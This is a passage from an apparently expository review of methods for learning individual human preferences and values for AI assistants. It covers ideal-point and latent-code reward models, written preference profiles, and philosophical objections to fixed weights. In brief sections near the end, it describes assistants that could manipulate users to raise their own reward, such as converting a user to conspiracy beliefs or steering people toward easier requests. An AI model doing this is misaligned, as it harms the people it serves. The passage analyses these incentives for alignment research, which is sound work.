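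But the bound only measures how well training error predicts error in the population, so a low bound does not guarantee useful features. If each person makes only one choice, the data cannot show which tastes go together. Learning the features therefore requires many people and at least a few choices from each. The bound also assumes that the raters are a random sample of the eventual users.

### Ideal points

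In a linear model, if somebody likes long answers, a longer answer is always better, other things being equal. PAL, the method of Chen and colleagues, can instead represent a person by an *ideal point*, the answer they would like best, and score other answers by how close they are to it. In the simplest case, the reward is

r(x) = −‖x − a‖² = −‖x‖² + 2a·x − ‖a‖²

where x is the answer's position and a is the person's ideal point. When a person compares two answers, the last term cancels out because it is the same for both. The first term does not depend on the person. What remains is 2a·x, which is linear in a, so this simple ideal-point model is a linear model with one extra feature, ‖x‖², that has the same weight for everybody. PAL also uses a neural network to learn what counts as close.

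PAL learns K prototype ideal points from everyone's choices and describes each person's ideal point as a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Suppose that only length matters and the prototypes are 100 and 400 words. Someone with equal weights on both has an ideal length of 250 words. Because the weights sum to 1, PAL has to learn only one of them for a newcomer. For a version of PAL with a linear network, Chen and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons required from a newcomer grows with the number of prototypes, not with the number of dimensions used to describe an answer.

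In a test on Reddit summaries, a majority of users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. Given 10 choices from each new user, PAL correctly predicted 92% of new choices, compared with 55% for an earlier personalisation method. The test was easy because the researchers assigned preferences by length and gave PAL two prototypes. PAL also represents each person as a weighted average of the prototypes, so with prototypes at 100 and 400 words, it cannot represent someone who wants 600.

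### Hidden codes and posterior collapse

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) drops the linear formula. Its method, VPL, uses two neural networks. An *encoder* turns some of a person's choices into a probability distribution over a *latent code*, z, a short list of numbers that describes the person. A reward network then scores an answer using a code. VPL needs no fitting for a new person, because the encoder computes the distribution directly from their choices.

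VPL's reward network can be nonlinear in the code. For instance, one number in the code could run from novice to expert, with the preference for worked examples rising at first and then falling. A linear model would need more than one weight to represent this. But with a nonlinear reward, the reward at the average code is generally not the average reward, so VPL has to draw several codes and average the scores. Lee and colleagues also keep a distribution over each person's preferences, but their reward is linear, so they can compute the average reward directly from the average preferences.

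Training adjusts both networks to maximise

E[log P(choices | z)] − KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z))

The first term is an average over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution, q, and is high when the codes help predict the person's choices. The second term penalizes q for differing from a fixed prior, p, which is the same for everybody. The penalty is zero if the encoder produces the prior for every person.

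This can lead to a training failure known as *posterior collapse*. If the reward network can predict most choices from the text of the answers alone, it may learn to ignore the code. Distinguishing between people then no longer improves the predictions, and the encoder can eliminate the penalty by giving everyone the same distribution. The model still looks personalised, but it scores answers the same way for everyone.

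*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports this failure in VPL. The researchers reversed every choice a user had made, to simulate someone with the opposite tastes, and compared the encoder's distributions for the original and reversed choices. In collapsed models, the code carried no information about the user. They suggest that the code is unreliable early in training because choices are noisy and long texts are hard to compress, so the reward network learns not to use it.

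The same reversal also provides a remedy. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, encourages the encoder to give reversed answers a code with the opposite average and the same spread. It then holds the prediction network fixed and adjusts each person's code for 100 steps to fit their answers better. Encoders may also make poor use of additional choices, a weakness this adjustment addresses. In a test by Shenfeld and colleagues on simulated users, VPL scored 78% after 5 choices and 80% after both 10 and 20, while PReF rose from 77% to 85%. Bose and colleagues also found that VPL improved little with more choices.

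Reward factorization is less prone to collapse because feature scores become a reward only when the system multiplies them by a person's weights. Training can still give everyone nearly the same weights, but the basic linear methods have no penalty that pushes it to do so.

### Reading the learned features

Learned features come without names, but that is not the only obstacle to reading them. The same choices also fit many different sets of features. In the table above, the program could replace brevity and warmth with their sum and their difference:

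| | Weights on brevity and warmth | Weights on their sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3 |
| Ben | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, −0.3 |
| Carla | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0 |

Pair 3 differs by 1 on brevity and −1 on warmth, so it differs by 0 on their sum and 2 on their difference. Ana's gap is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, as before, and every other cell stays the same. Further choices could never show which version is right. Yet under the new weights, Ana and Ben appear to share one value equally and disagree completely about another.

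Shenfeld and colleagues note that any invertible matrix can transform the features in this way if the weights change to compensate. They add a penalty on large weights, which stabilises the weights' scale but still allows the features to rotate. LoRe's rule that weights cannot be negative would exclude Ben's −0.3, but it does not generally make the solution unique. A system that retrains its features may therefore end up with different axes and would then have to refit everyone's weights.

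Defenders can point out that, for fixed gaps, every version makes the same predictions, so the choice of axes does not matter for choosing answers. It can matter when a system has little data about someone. A prior under which most weights are likely to be close to zero favours Carla's weights in the second version, where one of them is zero, over her weights in the first.

One way to make the weights readable to the people they describe is to choose the axes by a fixed rule and then name them. PReF used principal components, which order the axes by how much of the variation in the features each one explains. It then showed GPT-4 the answers with the highest and lowest scores on each axis and asked what distinguished them. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to the traits used to create the simulated users, so the method can recover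 simple traits that were present from the start. Real disagreements may produce axes that mix several traits, and PReF did not test whether people could use the labels to correct their own weights.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid the problem by also having people judge outcomes separately on each named value, since rotating the features would contradict these judgments. But with three values, each pair of outcomes requires four judgments instead of one, and somebody has to list the values first. A designer can also combine the two approaches. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding handwritten features, such as safety or factual accuracy, to the learned ones.

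### Whose disagreements the features capture

Learned features depend on who made the choices. If 1% of people share a taste, a random sample of 100 raters has a 37% chance of including none of them. Even if it includes one or two, their choices may look like noise. If all the raters share a taste, the system has no examples of people without it and may not learn a separate feature for it. A newcomer who doesn't share that taste then has no weight that captures the difference.

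PReF's human study may illustrate the problem. Some volunteers preferred the personalised answers almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. PReF's features came from simulated users who differed on only seven attributes, such as formality and humour, and Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that none of these mattered enough to some volunteers. The volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, most likely a narrower group than the users of a public chatbot.

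However, a shared reward model also depends on who made the choices, and it may lose more accuracy when the sample is unrepresentative. Barreto and colleagues trained both kinds of model on simulated raters whose tastes were more or less varied than those of the eventual users. Both became less accurate, but the shared model's accuracy fell much more. A newcomer can still reweight features learned from an unrepresentative group, whereas a shared model gives them that group's average. Reweighting helps only if the features cover what the newcomer cares about. They did here, because raters and users differed on the same 13 properties.

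Chen and colleagues propose adding prototypes as new kinds of users arrive, but leave this for future work. A system could detect that it predicts a newcomer's choices badly and collect more of that person's choices. But to learn the missing feature from disagreement, it would also need choices from other people who share the newcomer's taste.

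## The case for recording values in words

When the hypothesis space consists of written descriptions instead of lists of numbers, a reader who likes stories in which wrongdoers make amends can say so in one sentence. The system doesn't need a designer who thought of that feature in advance or many other readers who share the taste. A language model can use the description to judge a new story, so nobody has to translate it into weights.

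### What a sentence adds to a choice

A sentence can carry far more information than a choice between two answers. Suppose an assistant considers four features, including brevity and warmth, and five possible weights for each, from −1 to 1, with all 625 combinations equally likely. A user says, "Keep it short, I don't care about the tone." Taken literally, this leaves only the two positive weights for brevity and a weight of zero for warmth, which reduces the 625 candidates to 50 and provides 3.6 bits of information. A choice between two answers provides at most 1 bit on average.

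Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, attribute the difference to people forming preferences over the features of items, not the items themselves. A click on a novel counts in favour of all its features at once, while a remark, like the traveller's about JetBlue, can identify the one that mattered.

One study compared three records of users' tastes: a table of the items each user had interacted with, a free-form text profile, and a set of features that a language model extracted from the profile. For users with little history, predictions from text were much better than those from collaborative filtering, which relies on patterns in many users' interactions. Predictions from text remained competitive as histories grew. The compact set of extracted features kept most of the text's predictive value, and combining all three records worked best.

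These last two results are evidence against using descriptions alone. If a few features retain most of what the text conveys, a weight vector may do nearly as well once the features have been drawn from language. Interactions also seem to contain information that the profiles leave out. *Textual User Taste* (2026) likewise treats written profiles and numerical summaries of behaviour as complementary in a production recommender system.

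According to *SteerEval* (2026), written profiles in recommenders are mainly intended to let users inspect them, and most studies have found that these recommenders are about as accurate as existing ones. Another advantage, described in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026), is that any language model can read a written profile, whereas a user's vector is tied to the model that produced it. That paper's method updates the profile by rewriting it in light of new interactions. Unlike updating by Bayes' rule, rewriting can give different results depending on the order of the evidence, and it can lose old but important details.

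### From remarks to weights

Several methods keep a weight vector but use language to learn it or explain it. In an early example, Lin and colleagues used a flight-booking game and tested how often the average inferred weights picked the right flight from three new ones.

| Evidence used | Correct flights |
|---|---|
| Only the flight that the remark pointed to | 52.8% |
| Only the remark, as a description of the traveller's tastes | 57.8% |
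| Both | 59.1% |
| Three of the eight weights known exactly, nothing known about the rest | 60.2% |

Remarks helped most at the start of a game, because speakers tended to mention their strongest preferences first and then repeated themselves. Each new flight revealed something about every feature, so the flights became more useful as the game went on.

The players could look up their assigned weights whenever they spoke, but people describing their own values have no such list. The study therefore shows only how well a system can interpret remarks from people who already know their preferences.

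### Drawing out a person's own definition

People who do not yet know what they want may need help working it out. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that uses conversation to help someone define a value such as respect, without using any weights.

In the first study, 21 people watched a simulated agent pick apples on a grid divided into four orchards, each with a different owner. The system grouped the agent's possible paths by similarity and showed each person a typical path from each group. The person said whether the agent was behaving respectfully and explained why. A language model then guessed which features the person was using and suggested others. In an example from *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), the model guesses that the person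 cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard and asks whether picking up garbage matters too. After the person replied, the system asked about the path with the most uncertain classification. The final reward model was a language model that used the whole conversation to classify new paths as respectful or disrespectful.

In a second study, nine people said what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. The table compares the system with the same kind of language model without the reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on labelled examples.

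| | Respect, 21 people | Driving dilemmas, 9 people |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue, 4 or 6 examples | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations, no reflection | 59% | 53% |
| One network per person, 30 examples each | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everybody, 30 examples from each | 48% | 77% |

The respect scores give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. Dialogue did best on respect, where people disagreed widely. Participants used 12 features between them, and only one pair used the same set. One person cared only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each considered seven features. People agreed more in the driving dilemmas, and the networks received a ready-made list of 26 numbers describing each case. With 30 examples, the networks easily beat dialogue. The dialogue system used GPT-3.5, an old model, so a current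 one might do better.

The conversation also changed some of the views it was meant to measure. Five participants in the first study reconsidered their definition of respect after reading the system's suggestions. They labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so some of its advantage may come from people adopting criteria that the system had proposed. Blair and colleagues consider such changes part of the purpose because they think people in unfamiliar situations construct preferences instead of recalling existing ones. On that view, a designer has to decide which suggestions count as help and which as undue influence.

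### Weights to words

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) pairs each feature with a plain description and a direction in a language model's representation of text. This representation has 4,096 numbers for each option, far too many to weight from a few choices. Most differences between two options are also irrelevant to the choice. For example, a student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes and probably does not care that Brown comes first in the alphabet.

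The method uses a language model's knowledge of why people choose things to find a short list of relevant features:

1. The language model reads pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one.
2. It condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, with a description of each end. For films, one dimension runs from emotionally neutral to highly emotional.
3. It compares options on each dimension, and the program turns these comparisons into scores.
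4. The program finds the direction in the 4,096 numbers that best predicts the scores.

After each choice, the system can show people what it would infer, such as that they love emotional films, and let them correct it. The program combines the corrections with the choices by finding the weights w that minimise

−log P(choices | w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − s‖²

where s is the weight vector implied by the person's corrections. The second term discourages large weights, and the third pulls the estimate towards s. This is equivalent to finding the peak of a posterior whose prior depends partly on what the person said. The number μ sets how much their words count.

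Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices not used for fitting.

| | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, compared with 10 random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Letting people confirm or remove inferences, compared with named dimensions alone | +4.5 | −0.7 |
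| Letting people change the strength of inferences, compared with named dimensions alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All the gains were statistically significant, and the small loss was not. Random dimensions are a weak baseline, but the named dimensions also did better on dilemmas than the 10 dimensions that capture the most variation between options, and about as well on films. Making the features readable did not reduce accuracy in these two domains. Corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices.

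Chatbot answers may be harder to describe in words. Fifteen named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between answers, about a seventh of what the best possible 15 dimensions would capture. Much of that variation may be irrelevant to people's preferences, but the researchers did not test this.

### Written principles inferred from comparisons

A system can also write the description itself from choices people have already made. *Democratic ICAI* (2026) criticizes pairwise comparisons for recording a decision but not the considerations behind it, and uses debate to recover those considerations as written principles. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks a text's internal representation into many separate features. They look for the features that explain a set of comparisons, then describe those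 features in words.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested how much of people's taste such principles can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts with records of how people received them, such as upvotes for stories, prizes for papers and acceptance of software changes. They combined four methods of proposing criteria. In one, they gave a language model some texts with their outcomes, asked for criteria that would predict the outcomes, and repeated the process with the texts it got wrong. A language model scored every text on the resulting criteria, and a second model learned to combine the scores. They compared this second model with one trained on the full texts and outcomes as well as the criteria.

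The written criteria accounted for at least 85% of the predictable shared preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Adding criteria did not close the gap. On one story forum, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the score for predicting upvotes from 0.61 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the researchers estimated that more criteria would add almost nothing. The full model scored 0.79, or about 0.73 after they removed the influence of irrelevant cues. When people examined texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did, they could often name what the texts had in common, such as novelty or a twist, but found it hard to define these qualities more precisely.

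This is a serious objection to recording values only in words, although it concerns the tastes of groups. Spangher and colleagues treat purely personal taste as noise. The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgment. One person's taste might therefore be easier to put into words than a group's, but the study did not measure this.

### When words and choices disagree

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which their choices imply. The two differed in the film experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues. Letting people confirm or remove inferences did not improve predictions of their choices, yet they clearly preferred the resulting profiles to those based on choices alone. They also rated the corrected model's predictions as more accurate. The profiles they saw weighted their corrections more heavily than later analysis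 found best for prediction.

People may have preferred these profiles because they were flattering, or because they described tastes that 20 choices had failed to show. Measuring how well the profiles predict further choices cannot show which explanation is right, because that test treats the choices as correct. Suppose Ana says she values thorough answers but keeps picking short ones on her commute. A system meant to predict her next pick should rely on her past picks, but one meant to serve her considered goals might rely on her statement or ask her about the conflict.

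Most recommender systems favour revealed preferences, partly because people rarely provide anything else. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) lets users add requests in ordinary language and optimises for these as well as the usual signals, such as clicks and likes. Any such system needs a rule for how much each source counts, which is the role of μ in the formula above.

Even when people describe themselves accurately, they are often vague about trade-offs. Suppose a user says that brevity matters more to them than warmth. If the two weights sum to 1, the weight on brevity is above 0.5. The terse checklist about the job interview is the best of the three possible answers only if that weight is above 0.71. Between 0.5 and 0.71, the fairly short, fairly warm answer is better. The remark rules out the long, encouraging answer, but the user would have to compare the other two to settle which is better. Lin and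 colleagues also found that even players in their game who tried to describe all their preferences left the trade-offs ambiguous.

### Keeping a posterior over descriptions

Bayes' rule works for descriptions too. The system can get the likelihood by prompting a language model to predict what a person who fits the description would choose.

For tasks with a fixed set of answers, *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) sets the likelihood to 0.95 if the language model predicts the observed answer from the description and 0.05 if it doesn't. Suppose a user picks the terse checklist about a job interview and then a long, warm answer about a bereavement. If three descriptions start out equally likely, their probabilities update as follows.

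| Description | Checklist | Warm answer | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants short answers | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Wants short answers on practical matters and warm ones on personal troubles | 0.95 | 0.95 | 90% |
| Wants warm answers | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5% |

The winning description contains a condition that fixed weights on brevity and warmth cannot express. But this likelihood does not depend on how close a choice was. A wrong prediction makes a description 19 times less likely than a right one, even if the person barely preferred the answer they picked. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such a choice would be weak evidence.

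No one can list every possible description, so Zhang and colleagues keep a small population of them. They give a language model the mistakes that each description leads to, and the model proposes a revision. One version accepts or rejects each revision much as Markov chain Monte Carlo does, based on the latest examples. Another gives more weight to descriptions that fit the latest 40 examples and replaces the weakest with variants of the strongest.

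Exact sampling would also require the prior probability of each description, which is intractable to compute, so Zhang and colleagues leave it out when deciding whether to accept a revision. That step therefore doesn't penalise a description that merely lists the person's past choices, which would fit those choices perfectly but not help predict new ones.

The method still improved on a single description in all seven tests, which covered numerical prediction, classification and rule discovery. In one test, the label depended on whether the sum of a number's digits was even. The version with weighted descriptions was right every time, while an unweighted vote among five separately learned descriptions averaged 67% accuracy because wrong descriptions outvoted right ones. These tasks have correct answers, unlike most questions about what a person values.

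*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses a different likelihood in a game of guessing an animal from yes-or-no answers. It asks a language model whether each candidate fits every answer so far, uses the probability of "Yes" as a score, and discards candidates that score below 0.2. This suits a game with reliable answers. If the method were applied to a person's choices, one careless click could eliminate the right description, much as it can eliminate the right weights when β is infinite.

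Acting on a posterior over sentences also takes more work, because a system can average weight vectors but not sentences. It has to use the language model to evaluate each answer under each description, then combine the results.

Paraphrases make the uncertainty harder to measure. If the winning description appeared in the table twice, in slightly different words, each copy would have a posterior of 47.5%. The entropy would rise from 0.55 to 1.29 bits, although the assistant would be no less sure what to send. A system that chose questions by information gain could waste a question telling the copies apart. Zhang and colleagues measure uncertainty by how much the descriptions' predictions differ, which avoids this problem because paraphrases should lead to the same predictions.

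## The case against any fixed set of weights

A weight vector, whether over named or learned features, gives each option a single score for each person, using the same rule for every choice. Some critics doubt that a single score can represent what people care about. Others accept the single score but doubt that the rule stays the same from one choice to the next.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

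Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the dominant approach to alignment *preferentist*. It assumes that people roughly act to satisfy their preferences, and it defines alignment as satisfying one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. They object that a preference ranks one option above another without giving a reason. Suppose two people both pick a blunt answer over a flattering one, the first because she values honesty and the second because he finds tact tedious. A system given only their choices could not predict that a gentle but honest answer would please only the first.

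Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, measured how common this approach is. They took four highly cited papers on training models with human preferences, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% relied on maximising utility. The researchers also classed 53% as treating values as static, but this figure is unreliable because they agreed on that classification only 51% of the time.

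The review's choice of starting papers made it likely to find a high share of preference-based work. The review documents a habit, but a method can work even if its inventors never define "values". Some developers also claim less than the critics suggest. In its 2022 paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, one of the four starting papers, OpenAI described the result as alignment with a specific group, mostly labellers and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

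Better features can answer part of the objection. Adding a feature for honesty, scored by a language model, could give the two people who like blunt answers different weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in this, but they warn that such judgments can be complicated. For example, a system has to work out a person's goals before it can decide whether an action helps them.

They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which people evaluate the options by each value that applies, *commensurate* the results (weigh them against each other), and then decide. A fixed weight vector is one way to model the second stage, and it assumes that the trade-offs never change and always produce a ranking.

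### Limits that money cannot buy off

Suppose a parent has to collect her child from nursery by 6 p.m. She will work until 6 for a little extra money, but no amount would persuade her to leave the child waiting. An assistant watches her choose between shifts three times.

| Shifts on offer | Her pick | What fixed weights would have to mean |
|---|---|---|
| £100 until 5 p.m. or £130 until 5 p.m. | £130 | More pay is better |
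| £100 until 5 p.m. or £130 until 6 p.m. | 6 p.m. | An extra hour costs her less than £30 |
| £130 until 6 p.m. or £1,130 until 7 p.m. | 6 p.m. | An extra hour costs her more than £1,000 |

No pair of weights on pay and finishing time fits all three of her choices. A program using the Bradley–Terry model would have to treat at least one of them as a mistake, and might infer that she chooses carelessly.

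The designer can fix this by adding a nonlinear feature that equals 1 for any shift ending after 6 p.m. and 0 otherwise, with a weight equivalent to −£5,000. The reward is still linear in the weights, and it now fits every choice. But an offer of £10,000 would outweigh the penalty. If the stakes have no upper limit, the designer needs a different kind of rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention *lexicographic* orderings, in which one value always takes priority over another, and constraints that the system must satisfy before it maximises anything else.

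Strict priority works badly when outcomes are uncertain. Any shift carries some risk that a delayed train will make the parent late, so a system that gave punctuality absolute priority would keep her at home. With the finite penalty, a 1% risk of being late adds an expected penalty of £50, which is closer to how most parents behave. A constraint can also allow for risk, for instance by ruling out any shift with more than a 1% chance of lateness.

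Promises are harder to score because whether an action keeps one depends on what someone said earlier. A reward that adds up separate steps can reflect this only if the description of each step records the promise. A better feature would fix this problem, as it would for the nursery deadline, so neither case rules out weights in general.

### Options with no common scale

Nonlinear features do not help when a person cannot rank the options at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither, yet not consider them equally good. If they did consider them equal, an extra £100 for moving to one of them should settle the choice, so someone who is still torn did not. No single score for each option can represent this, because unequal scores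 imply a preference, and raising either of two equal scores breaks the tie.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) traces the argument to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. If he was right, no consistent utility function can represent a person's values completely. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites some evidence of this problem from experiments by Cettolin and Riedl, in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

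Choice data can hide the fact that someone could not compare two options. In an example from *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona. They may prefer Lisbon, but they would make the same pick if they could not compare the two and chose arbitrarily, or if they had talked themselves into preferring Lisbon. Preference datasets generally force people to choose, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that this can make a fully rational person look less than rational. If the would-be emigrant picks at random both with and without the extra £100, a Bradley–Terry model would suggest that they hardly care about money. An "About Equal" button would not help, because it would record a tie rather than an inability to compare.

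One reply is to keep the scores separate and discard an option only if another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The system can also keep a set of weight vectors and rank one option above another only when it scores higher under every vector in the set. Although this set looks like a posterior, it is spread out because the person has not settled the trade-off, not because the system lacks information. Further questions should narrow a posterior, but here they may only push the person into an arbitrary answer.

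Both methods can fail to narrow the options to one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant would then help the person understand the remaining options and let them decide. This is sensible for a decision about emigrating but impractical for the many small decisions involved in writing one answer. Written principles don't avoid the difficulty. *The Specification Trap* notes that a system guided by them must still decide which principle takes priority in each case, and the principles do not determine this.

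### Preferences formed by the question

Decades of psychological research suggest that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. They may choose one option over another and then give the rejected one a higher rating. They also react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for similar effects in AI training data. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where a person had rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real opinion and 14 reflected a preference constructed on the spot. These shares apply only to the inconsistent ratings.

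In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were. The researchers considered three pairs of these requests equivalent in meaning. People's two ratings differed by at most 15 points in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls a score of 100, and a reworded version 0. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably real when one answer is clearly better, but a sizeable minority of these ratings depended heavily on the wording. The problem was not confined to a few careless people. Across all the similar requests in this dataset, including some that did differ in meaning, the typical person's scores differed by at least 15 points on about a third of the pairs they rated.

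The choice model already allows for random inconsistency. If someone picks A over B in 75% of situations, they have a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a system can reasonably learn from it. Systematic effects, such as those of wording, are harder to handle, because asking more questions the same way makes the system more certain but not more accurate. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment that changed only the wording of the question. When the wording favoured a particular choice model, the answers fitted that model better, and a system trained on them reached near-optimal behaviour more often than one trained on answers to a neutral question. Designers can use this to get cleaner data, but it also confirms that the answers depend on how the question is worded.

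Weights that depend on context are a partial reply. The reward becomes

r(x, c) = w(c)·φ(x)

where c describes the situation. Ana's weight on brevity could then be 0.8 on her commute and 0.3 at her desk. Researchers have estimated weights that vary with the prompt from votes on Arena. Context-dependent weights work well when a person has good reasons to want different things in different situations. They work less well for framing. A system can learn that a patient is more cautious when it mentions mortality than when it mentions survival, but this does not tell it which set of weights to act on. And when someone has no opinion, the system should learn nothing from the answer, as if β were 0. Asking the same thing twice in different words can help to identify these cases.

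Context-dependent weights can also create a bad incentive. A system that maximises total reward over time gains by steering people into contexts that yield more reward, for example by persuading them to make easier requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the system compare only futures with the same sequence of contexts, but say it is unclear how to build this at scale.

### Values that change

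Multiplying the likelihoods of a person's choices assumes that one set of weights produced them all. The earlier assistant had three candidate vectors (brevity only, balanced and warmth only), with equal priors and β = 2. Suppose its user cares only about brevity and picks the briefer answer five times, then after a bereavement cares only about warmth and picks the warmer answer five times. If the briefer answer in each pair scores one point higher on brevity and one point lower on warmth, the assistant ends up assigning 97% probability to the balanced vector, even though it never described the user.

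Letting the weights drift solves this problem. The system can model small changes in them between choices, or it can give old choices less influence. If each choice counts 70% as much as the next one, the same ten picks give the warmth-only vector a probability of 71%. But at this rate, even an endless history counts for no more than about three recent choices, so the system's estimate always stays somewhat uncertain, even for a person whose values stay the same.

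Weights that change over time can track a person's values, but they don't determine which version of the person the system should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. The problem is worse when the system can influence what people want. In another example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure at +100. If the assistant scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, converting him gives the highest total over three or more steps. Tracking Bob's weights perfectly would not prevent this, because the assistant is already using his current weights to score each step.

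Serving only the original preferences also causes problems. If Bob had been a believer at the start, the assistant would try to keep him one. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and then to remain one.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, including a person's final preferences and the preferences they would have developed without the AI. Each could either reward influence that people may not want or make the system too cautious to be useful. The most careful one allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

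The numbers alone do not show whether an influence is good or bad, since the same figures could describe a teacher who wins over a reluctant student. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

### Uncertainty about one's own values

Some changes of preference look more like discoveries. On one account, people learn about their values from evidence such as pleasure and disgust, and may discount some of that evidence on reflection. Someone revolted by a dish of ant larvae may attribute the feeling to a general aversion to insects and decide that it reveals little about what they value. If this account is right, people's choices reflect their own estimates of their values, and a system that learns from those choices is inferring the estimates rather than the values themselves. Sceptics reply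 that someone who tries the larvae and enjoys them has learned about the dish, or has changed, but has not discovered a value they already had.

People also seem to have limited insight into their own choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers in each of 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants did not point out 91% of the swaps. One had picked an answer explaining how the name Lucifer came to be linked with Venus, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

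Some participants may have noticed a swap without mentioning it, since 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation. People may also know their important values better than their taste in chatbot answers. In earlier experiments, participants detected 33% to 50% of swaps involving moral and political attitudes. Still, the result suggests that when a system shows people their inferred weights and asks for corrections, those who approve a weight may just be accepting a plausible suggestion.

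A posterior over weights handles this objection fairly well because it treats the person's values as unknown. The system can also aim for what someone would choose if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution. It works when people change their minds because they have learned something, but it does not settle what to do when someone adopts a new way of life or when their preferences have adapted to oppressive circumstances.

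### Preferences about preferences

Armstrong proposes a way to resolve conflicting and unfinished values in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. He starts with statements that a person might agree with, such as "I want to keep slim". Each statement v has a weight for how strongly the person holds it, and an endorsement for how far it approves or disapproves of each reward R. In a simple version, the final weight on a reward is

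weight on R = max(0, Σ weight(v) × endorsement of R by v)

Armstrong's example is a person torn between eating bacon and staying slim. Suppose they hold "I like eating bacon" with a weight of 0.6 and "I want to keep slim" with a weight of 0.8, and each statement fully endorses its own reward, so slimness counts for more. If they also hold "I'm not worried about my weight" at 0.5, and this statement fully disapproves of the slimness reward, the weight on slimness drops to 0.3 and bacon counts for more. The weight cannot fall below zero, because not worrying about being slim is different from wanting to be fat. Statements can also endorse or reject other statements, such as short-term desires.

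For questions a person has not thought about, the scheme predicts the weights they would develop in possible futures and averages them. It includes only futures in which they consider the question and the AI does not unduly influence them. Someone might reject liposuction if they first hear of it as a way for lazy people to cheat, but accept it if they first hear of it as a way for efficient people to optimise. Averaging over such futures reduces the effect of any one framing. It also allows for learning, since someone who gets slim and finds no satisfaction in it would give slimness less weight.

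Armstrong says defining undue influence is critical and still unsolved, and Carroll and colleagues found no satisfactory way to avoid the same problem. Averaging can also produce weights that don't describe anyone. If a person is equally likely to end up with a weight of 0 or 1 on some value, the scheme uses 0.5, which they will never hold. If they also want to agree with the AI's account of their values, the AI has an incentive to manipulate them towards 0.5.

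The scheme therefore helps with framing, learning and conflicts between a person's desires, but not with incommensurability, because it always produces a single reward function. Armstrong accepts some arbitrary choices in return for a result that avoids disaster and respects a person's strongest values.

### Weights for a bounded task

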